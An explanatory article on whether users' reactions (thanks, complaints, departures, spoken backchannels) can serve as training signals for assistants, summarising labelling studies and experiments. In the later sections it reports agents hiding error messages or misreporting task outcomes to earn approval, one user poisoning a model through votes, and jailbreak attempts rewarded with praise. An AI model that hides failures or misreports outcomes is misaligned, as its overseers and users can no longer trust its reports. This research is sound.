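Typed thanks may deserve a little more weight than spoken thanks. A caller needs some way to end the call, whereas Priya could have closed the window without being rude. But habit could explain her thanks just as well. The content of the thanks is a better guide. A bare "thanks!" could follow any reply, just as "mhm" could follow any part of a story, but "Thanks, the import error's gone" reports something the user saw happen.

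A goodbye isn't a reliable sign that the user is about to leave, because some companion apps respond to it by trying to keep the user talking.

### Leaving without a word

Abandonment means ending or dropping a request without saying whether the reply met it. Search researchers call it good abandonment when people leave because they already have what they need. This may explain up to about half of the abandoned searches that Li and colleagues studied in some markets. The same uncertainty applies to far more requests made to an assistant, because the answer is usually in the reply and the user has nothing to click.

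How much a departure shows depends on how often users leave after good replies compared with bad ones. In terms of odds, the rule is

odds of success after the user leaves = odds of success before × P(leaves | good reply) / P(leaves | bad reply)

Suppose that 70% of an assistant's replies are good, and that users leave after 60% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. A departure then raises the chance that the reply was good from 70% to about 78%. That chance would stay at 70% if users left equally often after both, and fall if they left more often after bad replies. A developer can't learn the real percentages from departures alone, because someone has to judge separately which replies were good.

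The ratio will also vary with the request and the conversation so far. Someone who asks for the capital of Portugal and leaves has probably finished, but someone who asks for help with a program may have gone to run it where the assistant can't see the result. Leaving after a complaint is a much worse sign, given how many of the complaints in *UXBench* ended with a failed attempt to recover. Giving every departure the same score would hide these differences.

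### Voice models that listen while they speak

Text chat has almost no true backchannels, because the user normally writes only after the reply is complete. A typed "ok" is closer to an acknowledgement, or to the first step in ending the conversation, because it comes too late to encourage the assistant to continue the reply.

Many voice systems also wait for the user to finish before they transcribe the words, generate a reply and speak it. A full-duplex model can listen and speak at the same time, so users can murmur "mm-hm" or cut in while it talks. *An LLM Is All You Need* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) describes one that works in 80-millisecond steps. At each step, the model takes in the latest slice of the user's speech and produces either a piece of a word or a timing marker, such as one for pausing or giving up the turn. This gives it more than 12 chances a second to continue or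 stop talking.

A model should keep talking when the user says "mm-hm" to encourage it, but stop when the user says "wait". It also has to distinguish the user's speech from other voices in the room. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) therefore puts backchannels, attempts to take the turn and third-party speech in separate categories.

*DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on these distinctions by playing recorded speech while each model was talking. Four commercial models, from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Alibaba, stopped for every real interruption but kept talking in only 57% to 73% of the cases where they should have. The six open models stopped for 95% to 99% of interruptions and kept talking in 47% to 92% of the other cases.

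Models are now fairly good at recognising that "mm-hm" isn't an interruption. They kept talking through backchannels 85% to 91% of the time on average, depending on the type of backchannel. Backchannels therefore weren't the main reason for the low scores, since the cases where a model should have kept talking also included background speech and remarks to someone else in the room.

They are much worse at working out what a backchannel means for the rest of the reply. When the backchannel called for no change, 73.3% of the replies that kept going handled it correctly. When one such as "Yeah. Yeah." meant that the user had understood and wanted less detail, only 4.5% of the continuing replies became suitably shorter. When a doubtful "Hmm?" called for a simpler explanation, 5.7% provided one.

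Those last two figures may make the models look worse than they are. Dong and colleagues took these examples from recorded human conversations, selecting cases where the speaker then shortened or simplified what they were saying. But a speaker can wrap up after "yeah" because they were nearly done. Even so, a model that almost never adjusts to "Hmm?" is missing a cue that most human speakers would notice.

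### Training on spoken conversations

Kyutai, the lab behind the full-duplex model Moshi, ran the largest experiment in training a voice model on its users' conversations. In *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions*, Wu, Mazaré and colleagues (2025) let a large number of people talk freely with Moshi. They noted that the recordings contained many signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction, but didn't use those signs as labels. For privacy, they transcribed the users' speech with word timings and then discarded the audio.

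The language model Mistral Large 2 read the transcripts and scored Moshi's replies on criteria such as helpfulness, accuracy, safety and whether they interrupted the user. When a reply scored badly, the model usually wrote a better one. If only the timing was wrong, the researchers could keep the words and change when they were spoken. They then recreated the conversation with synthetic voices, keeping the user silent during each newly written reply, so the new version left out any "mm-hm" the user had murmured over the original.

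This produced 154,301 preference pairs with distinct contexts. The only problem was timing in 57% of them and content in 20%, while the remaining 23% had both problems. Most of the timing-only problems were failures to answer soon enough. Wu and colleagues trained Moshi on 93,490 of these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model and makes the better reply in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

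Average accuracy on three sets of spoken questions rose from 36.1% to 39.2%, and the average score on two safety tests rose from 70.9% to 77.8%. Surprisingly little of this seems to have come from correcting what Moshi said, and training it to speak up apparently helped more. Training only on the pairs where it had stayed silent too long raised accuracy to 39.4%. Training only on the pairs with content problems raised it to just 36.7% and lowered the safety score.

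The trained model also talked more, with a measure of reply length rising from 20.8 words to 51.4. In conversations of about 30 seconds, annotators rated it higher than the original for coherence, engagement and relevance, but the results for longer conversations were mixed. The annotators worked from transcripts, so they could judge the timing only indirectly.

*Controlling Backchannels in Streamable Full-Duplex Models* (Züfle, Polák and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to produce its own backchannels. A small added component estimates, moment by moment, whether a human listener would be about to say something like "uh-huh", and the model says it once the estimate passes a threshold. Human raters gave the model's timing 4.37 out of 5, real listeners' timing 4.34, and randomly inserted backchannels 3.77. If listeners find "uh-huh" nearly acceptable in random places, we can't infer much from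 its position about what the speaker has just said.

*Multi-Faceted Interactivity Alignment in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (Ohashi, Zeghidour and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to improve backchannels, pauses, turn-taking and responses to interruptions. Züfle and colleagues report figures from one set of synthetic tests in which this training reduced how often the speech model Moshi wrongly took the turn during a pause from 44.5% to 22.6%. Ohashi and colleagues based the rewards on hand-written rules for each behaviour, and they say such rules become harder to design as the number of behaviours grows.

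None of these projects used the users' own backchannels as a reward, and no published study appears to have done so. The idea's one real advantage is timing. A "hmm?" four seconds into an answer points to a particular sentence, whereas a typed complaint could be about any part of a long reply. Specific responses, such as a gasp or a phrase that completes the assistant's sentence, would be the best place to start, since people rarely produce them without following what is being said.

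A developer who used backchannels as a reward signal would need the audio as well as the transcript. The same "mm" can express encouragement or doubt depending on its tone, and Dong and colleagues used both audio and words to tell the two apart. A developer who deleted recordings for privacy, as Wu and colleagues did, would have to classify each backchannel first.

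## Finding and labelling reactions in conversation logs

A raw log lists messages in order, often with timestamps. Before labelling it, a developer has to divide it into units that each contain one reply and one reaction. A unit usually consists of the conversation up to and including the user's request, the assistant's reply, and the user's next message. The developer labels the user's next message and uses that label to score the reply.

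A conversation with n user messages yields n − 1 units, since the first message has no reply before it, so Priya's four messages yield three. Each unit has to include the conversation history, because "What did we spend in Lisbon in total?" looks like a new question to anyone who hasn't seen her first question.

Many conversations contain no reaction to label. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examined 67 cases of people asking an assistant about a purchase, and in 49 of them the user sent no later message about the purchase. Counting every conversation with a second user message would have classed 23 cases as usable instead of 18, even though the later messages in five of them were about something else.

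Filtering also limits what can be learned from a log. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) removed requests that relied on tools or outside documents, so a conversation like Priya's would have been dropped before labelling.

### Five kinds of feedback

The most widely reused taxonomy comes from Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*. It has four negative categories and one positive:

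- Rephrasing: the user repeats or rewords the request.
- Pointing out an error with a correction: "No, I wanted…"
- Pointing out an error without a correction: "That's incorrect."
- Asking for clarification: the user asks for something the reply should have included.
- Praise: "Thank you!" or "Great!"

The fourth category is broader than its name. The annotators' guidelines include "Can you provide a code solution for this?", which asks for more content, while the instructions for the automatic labeller include "Are you sure?", which challenges the answer. The researchers also dropped an earlier scheme's category for cases where the user ignores an error and carries on. They had no record of which replies contained errors, so they couldn't have recognised these cases.

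One of the researchers labelled the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats with 25 models. Removing the offensive and non-English ones left 223, of which 77 contained a total of 101 pieces of feedback: 37 rephrasings, 24 requests for clarification, 18 error reports with a correction, 13 without one, and 9 cases of praise. A second annotator relabelled 68 of the conversations. On whether feedback was present, the two reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

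To label the rest, Don-Yehiya and colleagues described the categories to Mixtral, an open language model, and asked it to quote the user's feedback and name its type. A script discarded any quotation that didn't appear in the user's messages. This produced 173,859 samples from 334,319 conversations, with about 15 negative samples for every positive one.

The method flagged 134 passages in the hand-labelled conversations, and 58 of them matched the annotator's, a precision of 43%. It found 58% of the feedback the annotator had marked (its recall). Only 38 of the matching passages also had the right category. If the precision were the same across the whole collection, about 99,000 of the samples would not be feedback by the annotator's standard.

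Some of these errors are debatable. One user said they wanted to know how the model worked, got a general answer, and asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral labelled this a request for clarification, while the annotator considered it a new question.

Mixtral did no better when the researchers gave it no categories or asked it to rate its confidence. Without categories, it flagged 693 passages, none of which matched the annotator's. On a scale from 1 to 5, it rated its confidence 5 for more than 96% of its answers.

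Fine-tuning on replies that users had praised improved the models, but most of the gain came from training on chats of any kind, and choosing the praised ones added a little. The researchers fine-tuned three small models on about 8,400 positive examples, and a human annotator preferred the results to the original models in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. The originals were raw pretrained models, which are easy to improve on. When the researchers fine-tuned the largest one on randomly chosen chats instead, GPT-4 preferred it to the original 75% of the time, compared with 78% for the version trained on praised replies. The gap was four and six points with two other automatic judges. A further round of training that also used the negative examples raised the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model to the original to 79%.

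### Keeping ordinary follow-ups apart

The taxonomy has no category for a user who is simply continuing. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* has several, because it labels what a message does for shared understanding rather than whether it contains a complaint. It sorts these "grounding acts" into three groups:

- Advancing acts build on what came before, as when a user acknowledges a reply or follows it up.
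- Disambiguating acts try to settle something uncertain, as in "What did you mean by that?"
- Addressing acts respond to a failure. They include repairs, reformulations and restarts, in which the user comes back within 30 minutes and tries a version of the same request in a new session.

In this scheme, "Can you make it longer?" is a follow-up and therefore a sign of success, because the user is building on the story they got. Under the five-category taxonomy, it could easily count as a request for something missing, which is negative. Either reading can be right, since the user may have found the story too short or liked it enough to want more. People also find this distinction hard to make. When three annotators labelled 108 messages, much of their early disagreement was over whether a question was a clarification or a follow-up. They reached an average kappa of 0.71 only after discussing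 their differences and labelling again.

Priya's conversation shows how the two schemes can part ways.

| Priya's message | Five-category taxonomy | Grounding acts |
|---|---|---|
| "What did we spend in Lisbon in total?" | Rephrasing (negative) | Reformulation (addressing), or follow-up (advancing) if the labeller decides the meaning has changed |
| "No, I meant the other file" | Error with a correction (negative) | Repair (addressing) |
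| "ok thanks" | Praise (positive) | Acknowledgement (advancing) |

Both treat her third-position repair as a sign of trouble. They may disagree about her rephrasing, which may not count as a reformulation because it was slightly more precise than her first question. A strict labeller could therefore record a success right after the assistant gave her the wrong figure.

The schemes also differ on how to label "ok thanks". Labelling it as acknowledgement means only that Priya signalled understanding, whereas labelling it as praise means the assistant did a good job. *Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) is more cautious. It downgrades brief acknowledgements that add nothing new and doesn't count formulaic politeness as emotion.

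### Testing a labeller on whole conversations

Liu and colleagues adopted the five categories but labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat. Two of them labelled about half of the conversations independently. They agreed fairly well on whether a message contained feedback (kappa 0.70) and on whether to label it positive, negative or none (0.74). They agreed less well on how the user expressed the feedback, with a kappa of 0.60 for all five categories plus none.

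They then gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, instructions with worked examples. They tested it first on short extracts that earlier annotators had chosen for containing feedback. Every passage it flagged was right, and it found 69% of the feedback. On whole conversations, precision fell to 61% and recall to 36%.

The perfect precision on the extracts means little, because the test offered few chances for a false alarm. The published results imply that about 67% of the turns in the second test contained feedback, so flagging turns at random would have given a precision of about 67%, which is higher than the 61% achieved. Newer models probably do better, but a developer would need to test them on complete conversations to confirm this.

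Even accurate labels can lead to rewarding the wrong replies. Liu and colleagues used an automatic toxicity scorer to compare 1,000 prompts that led to praise, 1,000 that led to negative feedback and 1,000 random ones from each collection. In both collections, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. The researchers read these prompts and found that users tended to praise the model for going along with improper requests. Many of the LMSYS prompts were attempts at "jailbreaking", or getting a model to ignore its safety rules, and users praised the model to encourage it to do so.

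The pattern didn't appear in every measure. On a rubric for prompt quality, which measures qualities such as specificity and complexity, praised prompts from LMSYS scored lowest, but those from WildChat scored slightly higher than random ones. LMSYS conversations come from Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models, which may attract more users who want to see which requests a model will comply with. The finding is a good reason to screen praised examples for harmful requests, but it doesn't show that praise is usually misplaced.

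### Why the counts conflict

Peng and colleagues classified 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat and found that about 82% were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. Liu and colleagues report that feedback makes up more than half of user messages at later turns. Taken at face value, the two studies give very different estimates of how common feedback is.

Much of the gap comes from definitions. Under the instructions for the 82% count, a follow-up question is neutral unless it contains a clear positive or negative cue. Liu and colleagues count "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as feedback because it implies that the first plot was incomplete. Under the stricter rule, it could count as an ordinary request. Jin and colleagues have a separate class for repeated requests that contain no feedback. In one example, a user got 20 ideas for summer-camp themes, asked for "20 more make them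 creative", and then asked for "20 more". The last request could equally come from someone who liked the second batch.

Feedback was also more common later in conversations in the sample that Liu and colleagues labelled. It appeared in 43 of 74 second user messages from LMSYS and in 24 of 25 from the fifth onwards. People with an unsolved problem have a reason to continue a conversation. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* found that in WildChat, the chance of a message addressing a failure rose from 12% to 30% when the user's previous message had done so.

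That LMSYS sample also reused conversations that the earlier study had released because they contained feedback, so it can't show how common feedback is. The WildChat sample was random but had only 34 conversations, and about half of its labelled reactions came from the fifth message or later.

The study's own figures are also hard to reconcile. Its counts by turn show feedback in 83% of the labelled messages, but its yes-or-no test implies 67%, and the averages published for its three-way test imply only about a quarter, which would be close to the count from *WildReward*. It would be unwise to rely on "more than half" without repeating the count.

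Differences between the collections probably explain less. Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran one labeller on 1,000 multi-turn conversations from each and found feedback in 454 from LMSYS and 485 from WildChat. These figures include any conversation, however long, with at least one piece of feedback, so they will always look higher than the share of messages that contain feedback.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) supports the lower estimate in a different setting. It labelled 535,737 rounds of conversation between a company's senior software engineers and a coding assistant. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of rounds were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Its labeller also had instructions to choose neutral when in doubt, which partly explains why the results are similar.

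By contrast, OpenAI's study of ChatGPT found that positive follow-ups were more than four times as common as negative ones by mid-2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). But Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* reports that the people who judged interaction quality to check the study's classifier rarely agreed with each other beyond chance, with a kappa of just 0.13. That is too little agreement for their judgments to show whether the classifier was right.

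A developer planning a dataset can reasonably start by assuming that about one follow-up in five will contain clear feedback, nearly all of it negative. Counting every request for more would raise the total considerably, but it would also include many satisfied users.

### Choosing a labelling scheme

It makes sense to label reactions in detail and merge the classes later. The categories helped Mixtral detect feedback, and corrections deserve their own class because they describe what to fix. For scoring replies, the developer can merge the labels into positive, negative and none, which people agree on more. Cutting the list to rephrasing and praise from the start didn't reliably help Mixtral, which began to output categories that weren't on the list, such as "Asking for Assistance".

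A message can also fit two labels. "Good answer could you please continue from 17 step" contains both praise and a complaint. Liu and colleagues found only 5 such cases in their sample of 443 messages, and they used a priority order to pick one label. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) allows several tags per message, which takes little extra work and preserves the praise.

The scheme should include an "unclear" label, separate from "no feedback". A user who moves on to an unrelated topic has given no feedback, while one who replies "ok" to a long answer may have given some. *The Verification Horizon* requires its labeller to quote the user's words as evidence and to prefer missing a signal to inventing one, but a dataset built this way over-represents blunt users.

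When a user's message is ambiguous, developers shouldn't let the labeller decide by grading the assistant's reply. The five-level instructions in *WildReward* allow this: the labeller may mark a good reply as positive and a poor one as negative. These labels may be useful, but they reflect the labelling model's opinion and are no longer independent evidence from the user.

*The Verification Horizon* tracks whether the user's verdict was fair as well as whether it was positive or negative. Both labels are worth recording separately, because an engineer may reject work that followed the instructions exactly, and the log should show both the rejection and that the work followed the instructions.

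The second is whether the feedback would apply to anyone else. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. That correction is useful for this user but shouldn't make every pasta recipe vegan. A language model judged that 47.9% of the negative feedback they extracted should apply to all users asking the same question. A human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of 165 such judgments and lacked the expertise to assess another 6.7%.

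An audit should start with randomly chosen whole conversations, in which two people label every user message without seeing the program's answers. They can then measure the program's precision and recall for each class. A random sample of 1,000 follow-ups might contain only ten cases of praise, so the auditors should also check a few hundred messages that the program labelled as praise. They need a separate sample of messages it labelled "no feedback" to find reactions it missed. They should also check long conversations and each major language separately.

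Even a perfect text labeller would miss much of what users do, such as closing the window, as Priya did, or copying an answer into a document and correcting a date there. If the product can record departures, copying and edits, and users have agreed to it, the developer can store them as events without deciding yet whether they are good or bad. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) also uses mouse and eye movements. It describes models trained to produce replies that users were more likely to point at, and both human annotators and a language model scored those replies higher. But pointing is ambiguous, because people may follow a difficult sentence with the cursor as readily as one they like.

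## When a user's reaction misjudges the answer

Training on a reaction can go wrong because the developer misreads what the user meant, or because the user was wrong about the answer. Priya typed "ok thanks" in response to a total of €2,815 that left out a hotel bill. If she was only being polite, labelling her reply as praise misreads it. If she was sincerely pleased, the label is accurate, but training on it still rewards a wrong total.

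A better labeller reduces misreadings, but it can't catch mistakes that the user never noticed. Those require checking the answer itself.

### Misreading the user

In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tested how much of users' dissatisfaction is visible in their next message. They used 107 English conversations with ChatGPT in which users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. Of the 824 user messages, 17.8% came right after such a reply.

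Each detection method's score is its precision (the share of flagged messages that followed a dissatisfying reply), averaged over looser and stricter settings. Flagging messages at random would score about 17.8%, and the best method scored 33.2%. GPT-5.1 scored about 26% when it was given only the user's message. Its score fell to about 20% when it was also given the assistant's reply, possibly because it misclassified ordinary changes of subject as dissatisfaction.

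The dataset is small, and a labeller trained on far more conversations might do better. But some of this dissatisfaction probably left no trace in the text, so no labeller could find it.

The same data has examples of users' words misleading in both directions. One user asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick, got them, and marked the reply as dissatisfying, even though their next message, "5 more", looks like they were enjoying the list. A Japanese user didn't mark a reply as dissatisfying, even though they then told the assistant that it had the wrong television broadcast in mind, which looks like a complaint. The correction still shows that the assistant missed what the user wanted, though the mistake didn't bother them much.

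Politeness causes a more dangerous misreading because it makes failures look like successes. A user who gives up on an assistant may write a warmer message than one who got what they wanted, since a satisfied user can just move on to the next task.

### How many thanked replies are failures

Take an invented assistant that fails on 40% of requests. Its users say thanks after 70% of the good replies and 20% of the failed ones. Out of 1,000 replies, 600 are good and 420 of those get thanks, while 400 are failures and 80 of those get thanks. So 80 of the 500 thanked replies, or 16%, are failures. In general, if f is the failure rate,

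share of thanked replies that failed = f × P(thanks | failure) / [f × P(thanks | failure) + (1 − f) × P(thanks | success)]

If the same users make harder requests, so that 80% of 1,000 replies fail, they thank the assistant for 160 of the 800 failures and 140 of the 200 successes. The users are as discerning as before, but 53% of the thanked replies are now failures. If a developer checked thanks on easy requests and then used it as a training label on hard ones, most of the replies labeled as good would be failures.

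If users can't see whether a request succeeded, they have no reason to thank the assistant more often after a success than after a failure. When they thank it equally often in both cases, their thanks are uninformative, as with departures, and the share of failures among thanked replies equals the overall failure rate.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 451 people to play airline and retail customers on 165 tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that scores an agent by checking the company's database afterwards. The participants judged 70.6% of the failed tasks to be successes, but only 67% of the successful ones.

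The agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with these participants. Together, the figures imply that about 38% of the tasks participants called successful had failed according to the database, compared with 36% of all tasks, so their approval was almost useless for predicting the score.

The participants may sometimes have been right. The benchmark accepts only one final state of the database, later audits found faults in some of its tasks, and its score can't distinguish a finished task from a correct refusal. The participants were also answering a survey, which is different from thanking someone spontaneously. But when users' judgments and the database check differ this much, a developer has to find out which is right before training on either.

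Users' misjudgements also tend to favour agents that make their work look good. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) describes a simple case in which the person judging an agent sees only a log of its commands. If that person isn't sceptical enough, an agent that hides its error messages gets a better rating than one that leaves them in. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for simulated users, found that users were more satisfied with failed tasks when the agent had misreported the outcome.

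### Honest reactions to something else

A user may ask for a formal letter, read it, and decide that a friendly one would be better. The user may then sincerely complain that the letter is "too stiff", even though the assistant did what the user asked. The complaint is a good reason to write a second draft, but not to make the assistant less likely to write formal letters in future.

A user's reaction can also misjudge an answer because of personal taste. Saito and colleagues found cases where one user sent a message after a dissatisfying reply and another sent a very similar message after an acceptable one. In *PersonaCUABench*, simulated users were sometimes unhappy even when a task was fully completed. Such reactions, like the request for vegan pasta, are better used to personalise one user's replies than to train the shared model.

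People also dislike refusals, even when the alternative is a false answer. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions each, with a mix of true answers, false answers and, for most participants, refusals. Participants were most satisfied with true answers, then with false ones, and least with refusals. They did rate the false answers as less accurate than the true ones.

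On a satisfaction scale from 1 to 5, unexplained refusals averaged about 1.2. Definite answers averaged almost two points more than refusals, although half of those answers were false. Adding a reason, such as conflicting information, raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 when participants saw two refusals. When they saw four, it rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which could have been chance. Refusing also did not make the assistant seem more careful, since participants rated its other answers as no more accurate.

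Refusals did worse than both true and false answers. Participants may have been right to be annoyed by refusals, since the questions all had known answers that a good assistant would have given, but that doesn't explain why they preferred false answers. If a developer rewards satisfaction, a model that doesn't know an answer will do better by guessing. This is why the WildReward project corrects for complaints about justified refusals before it trains on them.

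### Who thanks and who complains

So far the calculations have treated all users alike, but groups of users differ in how often the assistant fails them, how they express themselves and how many of its errors they notice.

In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria use a retail agent running on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The agent completed 50.6% of tasks for American speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was wider among people aged 55 and over (52.1% against 33.4%), though only 22 people in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English. Differences between countries were smaller and could have been due to chance.

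If an assistant succeeds less often for one group of users, thanks from that group are weaker evidence of success, even if everyone is equally polite. With the invented rates from above (thanks after 70% of successes and 20% of failures), about 22% of thanked replies to the Standard American English speakers would be failures, compared with about 31% for the African American Vernacular English speakers. The second group would also give fewer thanks overall, so a training set built from thanked replies would contain fewer of their conversations, and a larger share of those would be failures.

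Conversational habits also differ between groups of users. Nigerian participants asked questions in only 4.3% of their messages, compared with 9.8% across all participants. A developer who treats questions as a sign of trouble would count fewer problems among Nigerian users, whether or not the agent had served them better.

There is little evidence on languages other than English. Saito and colleagues found that comparing a message with the same user's previous one sometimes helped to detect dissatisfaction in English, but they saw no such benefit in Polish, Spanish or Japanese. They had only 20 Polish, 26 Japanese and 6 Spanish conversations, so the difference may be due more to sample size than to culture. Even so, the result is reason enough not to assume that a labeller tested in English works in other languages.

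Expertise affects which errors users catch. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), when a chatbot gave a wrong answer, people who trusted it more were less likely to reach the right one, while scepticism and digital literacy helped people get there. Nahar and colleagues found that people with a strong need for definite answers distinguished true answers from false ones less sharply than other participants did.

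Experts may complain more often only because they spot more errors, so a developer who compares complaint rates could wrongly conclude that the assistant is worst at the subjects its users know best. The developer can avoid this error by checking a random sample of replies to each group of users, regardless of how the users reacted. The developer needs those samples anyway to estimate how often each group thanks the assistant for a bad reply.

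### Deliberately false feedback

Some users may give false feedback on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single user could change what a model told everyone else, using only prompts and upvotes or downvotes. After training on these votes, models became much more likely to choose false statements in multiple-choice tests, including false financial news. Their scores on a general-knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine quality check would probably have missed the problem.

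The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned votes and much less on their share of the data. Large amounts of honest feedback didn't dilute their effect, perhaps because honest votes mostly concern other subjects and don't contradict the false claim. A developer who tolerates bad feedback as long as it stays below 1% is therefore using the wrong measure. It makes more sense to limit the number of training examples from each account and to look closely when many approvals support the same unusual claim.

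The attack was much weaker when models answered in their own words. They rarely repeated invented facts without very large amounts of poisoned data, although they did learn a preference for insecure code. The experiments used models with about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and commercial developers may filter feedback in ways the researchers couldn't test. Hillel and colleagues studied votes rather than ordinary reactions, but typing "perfect, thanks" takes an attacker no more effort than pressing a button.

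### Learning from reactions every night

Kongsilp's study of nightly training is the most thorough test so far of what happens when these errors build up. It ran small language models through 127 simulated "lives" lasting from 14 days to a year. Each model attempted 30 tasks a day, and a judge chose which attempts it would learn from that night. Regular exams on separate tasks measured its progress.

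Most of the lives took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model had to find and buy a product matching a request. Scores on the WebShop exam range from 0 to 100, and models began at about 13.

Kongsilp compared several judges. One used the benchmark's own score, which a real product wouldn't have. Another was given the type of reaction the simulated user had chosen, so it could never misread one. In two other conditions, the learning model judged its own work, with or without the user's comments. The last judge was a "feedback sense", a separate model that read only the user's side of the conversation. It was frozen, so the learning model couldn't influence it.

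| Judge | Simulated users | Average exam score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own score | Plain | 63.2 |
| User's verdict, read without error | Plain | 41.6 |
| The model itself | Plain | 27.0 |
| The model itself, with the user's comments | Plain | 23.1 |
| No judge and no training | Plain | 14.2 |
| Feedback sense, version 1 | Plain | 39.7 |
| Feedback sense, version 2 | Realistic | 22.5 |
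| Feedback sense, version 3 | Realistic | 45.1 |

Models that judged themselves learned quickly and then got worse. Without the user's comments, they averaged 55 on day 7 and 27 on day 14. Five models that also had the comments ran for a year, peaked at about 52 in the first week, and finished at 5. Changing how the model stored its nightly training didn't prevent the decline.

The feedback sense went through three versions, each of which could score a reaction as a clear success, an acceptable result, a partial miss or a failure, or abstain. The first learned mainly from the satisfaction labels in the WildReward data. It worked fairly well with plain users, who reacted with one fixed kind of sentence for each outcome. But when Kongsilp showed it a user who warmly thanked the assistant for trying and then left to look elsewhere, it scored the reaction as full praise.

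For the second version, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, labelled reactions from several public datasets and wrote more examples of difficult reactions. Kongsilp then tested this version on more realistic users, who sometimes gave up politely, settled for a poor answer or moved on without comment. Three of the version's five lives collapsed to scores between 0 and 3 after the first night.

Each of those three lives had learned from one to three conversations in which the user politely gave up and the feedback sense scored the reaction as a success. In one, a shopper had asked for men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60. The model bought nothing, and the shopper wrote, "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The feedback sense gave this reaction its top score with 92% confidence. The two lives that had not learned from any such conversations reached 55 and 57.

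The third version first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and gives a score only if it is. Sarcasm, hedging, silence and thanks for the effort don't count as clear verdicts, so they get no score. On recorded reactions from the earlier lives, this cut the share of give-ups and polite complaints scored as successes from 15.8% to 1.0%. However, the share of plain acceptances it recognised also fell, from 70% to 59%.

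That comparison makes the third version look somewhat better than it is. Kongsilp built it after seeing the second one fail, and its labelling instructions include an example almost identical to the loafer customer's message. Larger models don't necessarily solve the problem either. Qwen3-32B wrote politely unhappy and sarcastic reactions and then, even with the new instructions, labelled about half of them as approval.

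With the third version, four of five lives scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the scores of the lives that learned from true outcomes. The fifth fell to 0 after learning from a single give-up on its first night. By day 60, the other four had fallen to between 9 and 22. At most 10% of their lessons had been failures, but they got only about two lessons a day, compared with 20 or 21 for the lives judged by true outcomes.

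A shortage of lessons is the most obvious explanation, though some earlier lives kept their gains for two weeks with even fewer. Nobody has tested this explanation by limiting a life with perfect judgement to two lessons a day.

### When the customer can't see the result

The WebShop users knew whether the purchase was right. Kongsilp's last experiment tested the third feedback sense on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench with airline, retail and telecom tasks. Because the customers in τ²-bench couldn't see the database, they thanked the agent for some tasks it had failed, and these failures made up 80% of the lessons.

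Most of that 80% comes from how often the models failed. Judging by the exams, the larger model failed about 84% of airline and retail tasks before it had learned anything. Picking conversations at random would therefore have yielded about as many failures as picking those with satisfied customers, which is roughly what the formula predicts when users can't see the outcome.

How well approval indicated success depended on the type of task. In conversations recorded before any training, the feedback sense detected approval after 50% of completed retail tasks and 6% of failed ones. For airline tasks the relationship was reversed, with approval after 6% of completed tasks and 30% of failed ones. Some airline tasks count as completed only if the agent correctly refuses the request, so disappointed customers may explain part of the reversal.

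Over 30 days of learning from users' reactions, the larger model went from solving 23% of exam tasks to 4%. When it learned from true outcomes instead, it still fell to 13%. In that second run, about three quarters of the successes it learned from were airline tasks, where small models succeed more often. The model got somewhat better at airline tasks and much worse at telecom tasks, which it never practised. So filtering out failures isn't enough if the successes come mostly from one kind of task.

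### How far to trust the result

Across 97 WebShop lives, those with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to score lower on day 14. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 is a perfect inverse ordering. Excluding the lives judged by true outcomes weakened it to −0.61. Kongsilp points out that the correlation is also partly circular, because a collapsed model produces only failures, so any lessons it then takes must be failures too.

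The first night gives a fairer comparison, since all lives started from about the same level. Of the 20 lives that used a feedback sense in WebShop, seven learned from a failure on the first night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and it never received a lesson.

These collapses would probably look different in a commercial assistant. The models had only 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, and a feedback sense supplied at most six lessons on the first night, so one bad example could dominate the training. If a company pooled millions of reactions, a single polite shopper's reaction wouldn't make its model collapse. But the company could still train on a large share of failures if its users can't see the results.

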